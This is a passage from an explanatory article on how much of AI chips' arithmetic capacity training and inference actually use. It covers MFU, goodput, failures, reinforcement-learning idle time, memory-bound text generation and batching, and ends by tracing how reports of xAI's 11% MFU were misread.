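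For a single user, with the same model and number format, the memory allows this program to run at most 1.4 times faster, though an engineer looking only at MFU might expect 400 times. Gains beyond 1.4 times require the chip to do more with each parameter it fetches, usually by serving many requests together. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that batching and faster software raised an audio model's output on an H100 from 53 to 5,695 tokens per second, and its MFU from 0.096% to 9.95%.

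Mixture-of-experts models complicate this measure as well. The chip reads an expert's parameters once if two tokens both go to that expert, but must read twice as much if they go to different experts. The number of bytes it reads therefore depends on which requests arrive together. *MoE-CAP* (2025) handles this by counting only the experts that a batch activates, plus the stored results for earlier text.

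Nvidia's software has a memory activity counter, which measures the share of cycles in which data moves to or from memory. In practice it reaches at most about 80%, and it includes transfers that better software would avoid, much as HFU includes recomputed arithmetic. Memory bandwidth utilisation is stricter, but it still takes the model's size in bytes as fixed. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 could nearly double the speed of the 8-billion-parameter model without changing it.

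### Goodput

All the measures of speed so far can be high even on a training run that keeps crashing. In a mild example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for steady running, but an average of 18% including the slow steps after each restart.

Goodput counts only progress that lasts. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) describes a version for the company's own AI chips, known as TPUs, which multiplies three ratios:

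- scheduling goodput = chip-hours in which a job has all the chips it needs ÷ all chip-hours in the fleet
- runtime goodput = chip-hours of progress saved ÷ chip-hours in which the job has all its chips
- program goodput = ideal running time ÷ actual running time

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 chips is reserved for one job for 24 hours. The job can't start until all 1,000 are ready, and the last machine takes two hours to repair. Scheduling goodput is zero during those two hours, even though 99.9% of the chips may be available. Starting the program takes another hour. Later a chip fails, and the job loses an hour of unsaved work. That leaves 20 hours of lasting progress. If the same progress would have taken 8 hours on chips running at their ideal speed, the three ratios are 22/24, 20/22 and 8/20, which multiply to 8/24, or 33%.

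The split helps engineers see what to improve. Faster matrix multiplication would improve only the last ratio in this example, and saving progress more often would improve only the second. Google bases program goodput on the work the model requires rather than on how busy the chips are, so a faster program doesn't score lower for keeping the chips less busy.

Goodput does not measure whether a job was worth running. A training run that goes perfectly gets the same score whether the model becomes a successful product or is never released.

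## How much of its chips' capacity does a training run use?

Most large training runs use between 20% and 55% of their chips' 16-bit peak while they are running. Failures and restarts lower the average, and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, uses much less.

### Recent measurements

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* is an unusually detailed account of training Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters that uses 23 billion of them per token. It gives an MFU of 21% for steady running on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Other developers report similar or somewhat higher figures. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports 31% for Ling-1T, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% for a 718-billion-parameter model on its own Ascend chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% for a much smaller project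 on older A100s.

Benchmarks tend to give higher figures because they are short and engineers report the best result. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, tested the Allen Institute for AI's training software on Nvidia's B300. They sent tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work more evenly than a real model does, and used the highest speed they recorded. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, ran Llama 3 405B with Nvidia's scripts on Nvidia's own cluster.

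Nvidia's engineers report speeds in teraFLOP per second. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,060 per chip for a 2-trillion-parameter model, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 per H100 for a model with DeepSeek-V3's design. Both teams used 8-bit arithmetic, but the table divides their speeds by the 16-bit peak to make them comparable with the rest. The table marks these figures with an asterisk, and they would be half as large if divided by the 8-bit peak.

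| Date | Model | Chips | Format | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2026 | Beam, 501B | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Nov 2026 | Nvidia internal model, 2T | 12,288 GB300 | 8-bit | 47%* | Fan and colleagues |
| Oct 2026 | Test models, 13B–296B | 16–512 B300 | 16-bit | 34–40% | Tao and colleagues |
| Oct 2026 | Test model, 1.2T | 512 B300 | 8-bit | 38%* | Tao and colleagues |
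| Mar 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 design | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 37%* | *Megatron Core* |
| Mar 2026 | EngGPT2 | A100 | 16-bit | 21% | *EngGPT2* |
| Oct 2025 | Ling-1T, 1T | 2,016 Hopper GPUs | 8-bit | 31% | *Every Activation Boosted* |
| Aug 2025 | Llama 3 benchmark, 405B | 576–2,304 H100 | 16-bit | 54% | Patel and Nishball |
| Aug 2025 | Llama 3 benchmark, 405B | 576–2,304 H100 | 8-bit | 43% of 8-bit peak | Patel and Nishball |
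| May 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718B | about 6,000 Ascend | – | 30% | *Pangu Ultra MoE* |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 405B | up to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% | Meta |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540B | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | Google |

Ling-1T's figure probably also refers to the 16-bit peak, because its developers count the switch to 8-bit arithmetic as a 15% gain in MFU.

MFU has not risen since PaLM, although software has improved a lot. Patel and Nishball found that a year of software updates raised the MFU of a GPT-3 benchmark on the same 128 H100s from 34% to 54%. Newer chips and sparser models counteract such gains. According to *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), mixture-of-experts models spend much of their time sorting and copying tokens. Memory speed limits this work and has improved less than arithmetic speed, so MFU falls on faster chips.

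A design with a lower MFU can still be a good choice. Beam uses about a 21st of its parameters for each token. A dense model of the same size running at 54% would take about eight times as long to process the same text on the same chips, though it would probably also learn more from it. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) therefore compares designs by the FLOP they need divided by their MFU, which is proportional to chip-hours. This correction changed the ranking of designs.

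### Where the rest of the capacity goes

Ling-1T's developers published the MFU after each of their main improvements:

| Stage of improvement | MFU |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 16.9% |
| Better-balanced pipeline | 23.8% |
| Faster exchange between experts | 27.1% |
| Merged kernels | 29.4% |
| Less recomputation | 31.4% |
| For comparison: random routing | 32.8% |

The largest gain came from closing idle gaps in the pipeline. The developers had divided the model's layers into 21 stages on different chips, which a batch of text passes through in pieces, as on an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. If *p* equally fast stages process a batch in *m* pieces, the idle share of the time is

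(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four stages and 12 pieces, the chips are idle 20% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 15–25% as a rule of thumb for four stages. Unequal stages lose more time because the others have to wait for the slowest. One special layer in Ling-1T took 1.7 times as long as an ordinary one, and dividing the work more evenly made training 40% faster. Fan and colleagues used no pipeline, and in a test on a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their method was 27–31% faster than a well-tuned pipeline.

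Chips also have to exchange data. Groups of chips process different texts and then combine the resulting corrections to the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, they also send each token to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results. The second exchange took 14.8% of the time in a test by Tao and colleagues on four B300s. They calculated that overlapping it completely with arithmetic would speed up training by at most 17%. Exchanging data for one half of a batch while computing the other sped it up by 1%. The two activities competed for the same parts of the chip, so the exchanges took twice as long and the matrix multiplications 20% longer.

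Adding chips makes the exchanges take longer relative to the arithmetic, unless the batch grows too. In *MegaScale-MoE*, the MFU of a 352-billion-parameter model fell from 32% to 28% as engineers added GPUs without enlarging the batch. Fan and colleagues enlarged the batch in proportion and kept 98% of the speed per chip when they went from 4,096 chips to 12,288. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size the model learns less per token.

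Other losses come from memory. Normalising numbers or sorting tokens takes little arithmetic, so the tensor cores sit idle while the chip moves data. Engineers reduce this loss by merging several such operations into one kernel, so that data moves to and from memory less often. Merging also accounts for most of the apparent communication gain in Ling-1T's third row. It made training 13% faster, while cutting redundant communication contributed only 2%. Memory also limited the gain from 8-bit numbers in the Llama 3 benchmark. Switching to them doubles the chip's peak speed, but MFU fell from 54% to 43%, so training became only 1.6 times faster.

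A shortage of memory space also slows training. In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing intermediate results cut peak memory use by a quarter but reduced speed by 21%.

Mixture-of-experts models lose further time when some experts receive more tokens than others, because chips with fewer tokens wait for the one with the most. The last two rows for Ling-1T show a loss of about 4% from this imbalance. Tao and colleagues found that learned routing was 1% slower than random routing when every chip held all the experts, and 9% slower in a larger model with its experts spread over eight chips.

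Waiting for input data should take up very little time in text training. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, or 12.6 million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, the whole cluster needs about 50 megabytes per second, which one ordinary solid-state drive could supply. Reflection's software also loads text in advance. Saving progress is more demanding because a full copy of Beam's training state takes up 7.7 terabytes. Saving took 2.4% of Ling-1T's training time until the developers cut each save from 269 seconds to 30, which reduced the share to 0.8%.

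### Failures and restarts

The chips in a training run depend on each other at every step, so one broken chip usually stops them all. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The individual chips were fairly reliable. The run used 16,384 of them, so this rate amounts to one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

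Beam restarted 103 times in 21.9 days on far fewer chips, or about 1.6 times as often per chip. Newer hardware may be part of the reason. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on racks of GB200s, the GB300's predecessor, partly because the racks' copper connections were unreliable.

The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first training step, but the chips needed about another half hour to approach their normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart lost roughly an hour in total. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had recovered its speed. Overall, 77% of the elapsed time produced lasting progress (the run's "goodput"), and 1.7 of the lost days went to other uses of the cluster. Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection adjusted its alerts, changed how often it saved progress and improved its detection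 of faulty hardware. Goodput then rose from 73% to 92%, which means that much of the earlier loss was avoidable.

Developers also hold chips in reserve. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster that kept three of its 63 machines as spares, because a single slow machine delays the entire job. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and gave the others less important work until it needed them.

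In his May 2025 article for the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, Smolaks gave broader figures for these losses. He estimated that training servers operate 80% of the time and that, while they are operating, even well-optimised models reach 35–45% of the performance the chips can deliver. Multiplying these estimates gives an overall utilisation of 28–36%. He drew on research papers, operators' disclosures and benchmarks, so his estimate is partly based on the same kinds of evidence as the table above.

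Nvidia claims that failures and restarts account for 10% of the power data centres use, according to *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed for actual AI work* (Cawley, 2026). This is a vendor's figure, and a share of power is not a share of computing time, since chips also draw power while they wait, but it is similar in size to the time Meta lost.

### Why reinforcement learning uses less

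After the main training run, developers usually improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the time. *TAILROLL* (2026) measured it at 50–76% of each training step in its tests. Generating text uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity even when the chip is busy, and many of the chips are idle while the answers are being written.

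Chips are idle because some answers are much longer than others. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers at 50 tokens per second. Most have 2,000 tokens and take 40 seconds, but one has 30,000 and takes ten minutes. If the update has to wait for every answer, most of the generating chips do nothing for over nine minutes. Any chips reserved for updating the model wait the full ten minutes.

More chips would barely help, because the model has to write each answer one token at a time. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) reports that extra GPUs shorten the updates but do little to speed up the long answers. Leaving those answers out would make training faster, but *DORA* (2026) argues that they are essential because the model learns so much from them.

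In *TAILROLL*'s tests, the chips used for generation were idle for 17–57% of the generation phase. That is between 9% and 43% of the whole step, depending on which idle shares go with which phase lengths. *ReFlow* (2026) found idle shares of up to 60% when training a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The share depended on how the researchers divided the GPUs between generating and updating, since either group can be left waiting for the other.

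Asynchronous designs let the generating chips start on new answers while other chips update the model. In *ReFlow*'s worst case, 60% of the time is idle, so such a design could make training at most 2.5 times faster by removing it. Ling-1T's developers ran only the scoring asynchronously and cut training time by up to 30%.

The drawback is that some answers come from an outdated version of the model. *ReFlow* reports that allowing older answers soon adds little speed. *History Rhymes* (2025) points out that systems waste work when they discard answers that have become too old. Repeatedly recomputing stored results after updates also takes more chip time. *RollPacker* (2025) warns that asynchronous training often makes the model less accurate. It instead groups the problems that produce long answers into a few slow rounds, so that the other rounds finish quickly.

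Even a smoothly running asynchronous system performs few training operations per chip. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for Beam's reinforcement learning, with four to five chips generating text for every one updating the model. In *EngGPT2*, MFU stayed well below 10% throughout the stages after the main training. As developers devote more compute to reinforcement learning, the MFU of the main run becomes a less reliable guide to their average use of chips.

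### How much could perfect utilisation gain?

A training run's possible speed-up is 1 ÷ (MFU × goodput), if the MFU figure does not already include the lost time. Llama 3's training run averaged about 35% of peak over all its chip-hours, so perfect utilisation would have made it 2.9 times faster. The Uptime Institute's figures imply a factor of 2.8 to 3.6. Perfect utilisation would therefore make a well-run job about three times faster.

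Beam had more room for improvement, about a factor of seven, because its average MFU of 18% and its goodput of 77% multiply to 14%. Its token count gives a similar result. The run needed 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 13% of what the chips could have done at peak in 21.9 days. If the chips had run at peak throughout, the run would have taken about three days.

No real chip can reach its official peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 teraFLOP per second in small training runs on H100s. That is 56% of the official peak, but 70% of the 794.5 teraFLOP per second that the researchers consider achievable. Better software could therefore have made those runs at most 1.4 times as fast in the same number format.

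Using shorter numbers raises a chip's maximum speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) doubled training speed on GB200s by switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic and adapting the software to it, though this is a full gain only if the resulting model is as good as one trained in 16-bit.

None of these factors comes near a million. To gain that much from better utilisation alone, a training run would have to be running at 0.0001% of peak. At that speed, Llama 3's training would have taken about 74,000 years.

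## Why does generating text use so little of a chip's arithmetic?

The speed of a chip's memory usually limits how fast it can generate an answer for one person. Training largely avoids this problem because the developers have the whole text in advance, so a chip can fetch a parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases, called prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, which contains the user's question and any instructions, documents and earlier conversation. The system has all these tokens from the start, so it can process them together, as in training. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time.

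Suppose an H100 runs the 8-billion-parameter, 16-gigabyte model from the earlier example. Reading a 1,000-token prompt and writing a 1,000-token answer each require about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. At best, the chip reads the prompt in 16 milliseconds and writes the answer in 4.8 seconds. Writing takes 295 times as long because the chip fetches the 16 gigabytes again for each token of the answer, but only once for the whole prompt.

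Faster memory can speed up text generation even when the GPUs stay the same. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* describes a hobbyist who ran Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on a home-built computer with two gaming GPUs and most of the model in slow memory outside them. Moving nearly half of the model to faster memory made generation 41% faster with the same GPUs, while prompt reading became only 26% faster.

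### The key-value cache

Attention, the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones, could make generation far slower than this. At every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. It compares each new token with the keys of all the earlier tokens to find which ones matter, then combines their values. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that token, so they stay the same as the answer grows. The system therefore computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache.

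Trask's librarian, who rereads a 500-page document for every word of an answer, has no such cache. With one, the librarian would read the document once and take notes, but would still have to look through all the notes before each word.

The cached keys and values can also take up a lot of space. In each of its 32 layers, Meta's Llama 3 8B stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long. That makes 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 kilobytes in 16-bit format. A 500-page document has perhaps 170,000 tokens, so its cache would take up 22 gigabytes, more than the model itself.

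Designers have found ways to shrink the cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes how Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, stores keys and values in a compressed form. The cache then needs only about 35 kilobytes per token, but the arithmetic for attention during generation roughly triples or quadruples. The model runs faster because there is less memory traffic, even though it would look less efficient if you counted only operations.

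The cache saves the most work when an AI agent carries out a long task, because each step adds a little to a very long text. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives an illustrative request from late in a coding session. The system takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, reads 1,600 new ones and generates 390. Without the cache, it would have to read all 236,500 input tokens, about 150 times as many as it does with the cache.

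Trask's librarian comparison does apply when memory runs out. A system that serves many agents may delete one agent's cache to make room for another's, then read the first agent's whole text again when that agent returns. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a test of this by WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company. An eight-GPU server handled 512 coding sessions at once for eight hours. When it could keep caches only in the GPUs' own memory, 60% of its prompt reading repeated earlier work. Adding a shared store of solid-state drives raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so the workload probably suits its product, but the repeated work is a real problem. The usual monitoring figures don't reveal it, because a GPU looks fully used while it recomputes the same tokens, as WEKA's *New Research Challenges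 GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) points out.

### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory sets a program's maximum speed. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends it for judging how well a chip suits a workload. The model needs one number about the program, its operational intensity, which is the FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

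highest speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP per second) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

On a graph of speed against FLOP per byte, the limit rises in a straight line and then turns flat, like a roof. For an H100 in 16-bit format, the turn comes at

989 × 10¹² FLOP per second ÷ 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

A program below 295 leaves some of the arithmetic idle, however well its authors write it.

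Generating text for a single user involves too little arithmetic per byte read to keep the chip busy. Each parameter takes up 2 bytes and is used in 2 FLOP per token, so the program performs 1 FLOP per byte. The chip has to read all 16 gigabytes of parameters for each token, and it can do this 209 times per second. This limits it to 209 tokens per second, which uses 0.34% of its peak arithmetic rate.

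A chip of the same design can use more of its arithmetic by batching, which means generating tokens for several users at once. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares this to putting several passengers on one bus. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token, so with 64 users the program does 64 FLOP per byte and reaches 22% of the chip's peak.

That calculation leaves out the cache. All the users share the parameters, but each has a separate cache, and the chip must read all of them at every step. If each user has 4,000 tokens in a cache like Llama 3 8B's, the chip reads another 0.52 gigabytes per user. The next table gives the highest values the roofline allows, leaving out the arithmetic for attention, which would add about an eighth:

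| Users at once | Share of peak, no cache | Share of peak, with cache | Tokens per second for each user, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34% | 0.33% | 203 |
| 8 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 166 |
| 64 | 22% | 7.0% | 68 |
| 122 | 41% | 8.3% | 42 |

The table stops at 122 users because the model and the caches then fill the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Doubling the capacity wouldn't help much unless the memory were also faster, since most of the memory traffic is already cache reads. Even with unlimited capacity, this program couldn't exceed about 10% of peak.

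Generating text for one person at a time comes closest to supporting a claim of enormous waste. An H100 that does this all day could do up to 295 times more arithmetic. That is about a hundred times the possible gain for a well-run training job, but a millionfold gain would be more than 3,000 times larger still.

The gap between chips' arithmetic speed and their memory bandwidth widened for many years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1 years. More recently, the world's total memory bandwidth for AI has been growing faster than its total compute, by 4.1-fold per year compared with 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI estimates in its article on the compute crunch.

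### What limits the size of a batch?

The first limit is the memory for the caches, as in the table. This limit is much tighter for agents, because a few very long texts can fill the memory of a chip that could otherwise serve a hundred short conversations.

Response time also limits batch size, because a larger batch makes every user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies gives two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system from a November 2026 benchmark. With five requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, the total rose to 48,929, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. The system handled 307 times as many requests but generated text only 61 times as fast. Many people wouldn't want to use a service that slow, and the larger total, quoted alone, doesn't show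 how long they would wait.

Batching also requires people to use the same model at the same time. Demand falls at night and rises suddenly during the day, so operators keep spare chips ready. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts traffic and moves models between regions accordingly. It used 25% fewer GPU-hours on a recorded week of more than 10 million requests.

The problem is worse for models with few users. A cloud company that offers hundreds of models can't batch requests for different models together, because the models use different parameters. If it reserves chips for each model, most of those chips sit idle because requests are rare. Aegaeon, an Alibaba system that Xiang, Li and colleagues presented at a 2025 operating systems conference, lets several models take turns on a GPU. It can switch between them after any token, without waiting for a long answer to finish.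 It served dozens of models during a trial of several months in Alibaba's model marketplace.

The Aegaeon trial filled idle time between requests, which cut the number of GPUs needed for the models in the trial by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. A popular model that already keeps its chips busy would gain much less from sharing them. Aegaeon also doesn't remove the memory limit, because a GPU that switches to another model still has to read that model's parameters for every token.

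Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches than dense ones, because each expert works on only some of the batch's tokens.

### How much can better methods recover?

Chips can put idle arithmetic to use by reading one user's prompt while generating tokens for others. Engineers call this chunked prefill, because they cut the prompt into pieces that fit into the spare capacity. Epoch AI worked out its effect for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s, assuming prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Reading the parameters a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, no matter how many users share them. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. With *B* users, if the chips overlap the two kinds of work perfectly, a batch takes

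the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 users. Up to that point, each added user raises the rack's total output. Beyond it, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so adding users only slows everyone's answers. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, that point falls to 130 users.

Real systems fall short of this ideal. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the bottleneck, and 30% of their peak bandwidth when memory was. The 30% figure includes time spent moving data between chips. These losses cut the estimate for a rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The rack also processes eight prompt tokens for every token it generates, so at this rate it uses about 32% of its peak 4-bit arithmetic, not counting attention. Inference at full load can therefore use about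 as much of a chip's arithmetic as training does, mostly because of the prompts. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because the largest benchmark runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

Some operators instead run the two phases on different machines. When the same chips do both, a long prompt can delay everyone's next token. Separate machines avoid this delay, but the system has to send each cache across the network. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that the split makes better use of both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, although the chips' peak rates for both stay the same.

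The better arrangement depends on what users want. Nexithon Technologies summarises results for TaiChi, a serving system that combines shared and split machines. Sharing machines worked best when the first token had to come quickly and later ones could be slower, and splitting them worked best in the opposite case. TaiChi served up to 40% more requests within the time limits for both first and later tokens than the best alternative. Inference engineers call the rate of requests served within these limits "goodput", a term also used in training for a different measure, that of lasting progress.

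Speculative decoding makes generation more like prompt reading. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, fetching its parameters only once. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple the speed of generation at a fixed batch size. The method doesn't speed up prompt reading, so the overall gain is 1.6- to 2-fold. That gain disappears once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, because the large model performs extra operations checking guesses that it rejects.

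Shorter number formats also speed up generation. With 8-bit parameters, the limit for one user of the 8-billion-parameter model rises from 209 tokens per second to 419. If the arithmetic is also 8-bit, the chip's peak doubles too, so MFU stays at 0.34% even though the program runs twice as fast. The space saved can matter as much as the speed. Tom's Hardware gives the size of Kimi K3 as 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit format, while the model's developer released it in a 4-bit format that takes up 1.56 terabytes.

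Linking more chips closely together helps too. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis measurements of Nvidia's B200 running DeepSeek R1. Each GPU produced 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. In the rack, each GPU can hold a smaller part of the model, which leaves more memory for caches, and each expert can serve requests from all 72 GPUs.

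The largest gain in these sources came from software. According to Wing VC, AMD's MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to a free inference program. The gain was so large mainly because the software suited the chip badly in February, so we shouldn't expect another 19-fold gain from the same chip. Multiplying this gain by those from larger racks and shorter numbers could count some of them twice, since the later software may already rely on them.

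### Why FLOP alone misstate inference capacity

Two chips with the same peak arithmetic speed can differ widely in how much text they generate. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, Epoch AI, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index to compare them. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, relative to Nvidia's GB300. It accounts for arithmetic speed, the size and speed of the memory, the links between chips, and the number formats the chips support. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the standard task, in which each request has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process.

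Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 equals about 25 H100s by this measure. Its peak 8-bit arithmetic speed is only 2.5 times as high. A GB300 also equals about eight H200s, so an H200 equals about three H100s, even though those two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed. The H200 differs in its memory, which is 1.4 times as fast and 1.8 times as large. The threefold advantage is plausible because the model's parameters take up the same space on either chip, so all the H200's extra memory can hold caches.

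In a follow-up, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with sales data to estimate the capacity of all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, their capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the peak compute.

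The factor of 4.6 applies to one kind of work. A service that mostly reads new prompts depends more on arithmetic, so its capacity would have grown by a factor closer to 2.6. The choice of task can affect output more than a year of new hardware does. In its earlier article, Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if the prompts had 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if they had 128,000. Output differs by a factor of 40 even though the chips' FLOP per second are the same.

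Vendors' comparisons also depend on the task. NVIDIA says that the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200, on a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark counts only agents that get their tokens fast enough, so a strict speed requirement can leave an older chip with very few. Li's index has a different weakness, because it estimates what the hardware could do and ignores how good the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the output that the index implied.

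## How much AI hardware is idle, and can idleness explain a factor of a million?

Many AI chips sit idle, but not nearly enough to explain a factor of a million. The lowest well-documented average utilisation is 5%, in ordinary businesses rather than AI laboratories, and full use would improve on that by a factor of 20. For the world as a whole, even pessimistic assumptions give a factor of about five.

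### Ordinary companies

The 5% figure comes from the *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* by Cast AI, a company that sells software for cutting cloud bills. Kubernetes is a program that distributes work over a cluster of machines. Cast AI measured tens of thousands of clusters on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google during 2025, and continued the GPU measurements until April 2026. GPU use was about equally low on all three services. The clusters also used only 8% of their ordinary processors' capacity and 20% of their memory, so their operators were not much better at using cheaper hardware.

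Cast AI names no leading AI laboratory among its customers. Those it names include a cosmetics brand, a lender, a social media company and a digital subsidiary of Mercedes-Benz. One customer, the e-learning company ALLEN Digital, ran seven models that help answer students' questions. Its GPUs ran all day although the questions came in bursts. It cut its costs by more than 70% by letting the models share GPUs and by using smaller machines and cheaper interruptible ones.

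The best performer in the report reached 49% utilisation on H200s, in a single cluster of 136 chips, and 30% on H100s. That organisation could at most double its use of its H200s, while the average company in the sample could in theory get 20 times as much from its GPUs.

There are good reasons not to apply the 5% to all AI chips. Cast AI took its measurements before customers switched on its automation, and its press release calls the clusters "non-optimized". Companies that seek help with their cloud bills probably waste more than most. Cast AI also has an interest in reporting a low number, though that doesn't make its measurements wrong. It says the sample includes millions of "compute resources", but these include ordinary processors, memory and storage as well as GPUs, so the number of GPUs could be fairly small.

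Cast AI describes the 5% both as an average across clusters and as a fleet-wide average, which can differ greatly. Suppose nine clusters have 10 GPUs each, all idle, and a tenth has 1,000 GPUs that are in use half the time. Utilisation averaged across clusters is then 5%, but fleet-wide utilisation is 46%.

The meaning of "in use" is also unclear. Elsewhere in its report, Cast AI describes a cluster whose GPU utilisation rose from about 100% to 200–300% when programs began to share chips. A chip can't be busy 300% of the time, so that number is presumably the ratio of GPUs that programs requested to GPUs that the company was paying for, and can't be compared with the 5%.

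### The remark about xAI

In the written introduction to *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Anjney Midha, the hosts write that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "could be running at sub-10% MFU". MFU measures the speed of the arithmetic, not the share of GPUs in use, but people often cite the remark as evidence that xAI uses less than 10% of its GPUs. They usually attribute the figure to Midha, an investor whose company AMP pools computing capacity for AI laboratories, though the introduction doesn't attribute it to him.

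It seems to be based on a figure of 11%. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reported that Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had taken over as xAI's president, told staff in a spring 2026 memo that the training performance of the company's compute was "embarrassingly low" and that he planned to improve it significantly within two months. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* then reported that xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Its MFU in recent weeks had been around 11%, according to a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%.

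Later reports changed the meaning. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* presented an MFU as a share of chips in its headline, and contrasted it with 43–46% for Meta's and Google's "fleets". Those two figures match the best stage of Llama 3's training in 2024 and PaLM's training in 2022, so they probably come from single training runs. Huxiu's *都在说缺算力，90%的AI芯片却被“浪费”了？* ("Everyone says compute is scarce, yet 90% of AI chips are 'wasted'?", 2026) misattributes the remark to Midha, replaces MFU with "GPU utilisation" and concludes that 90% of the compute is idle.

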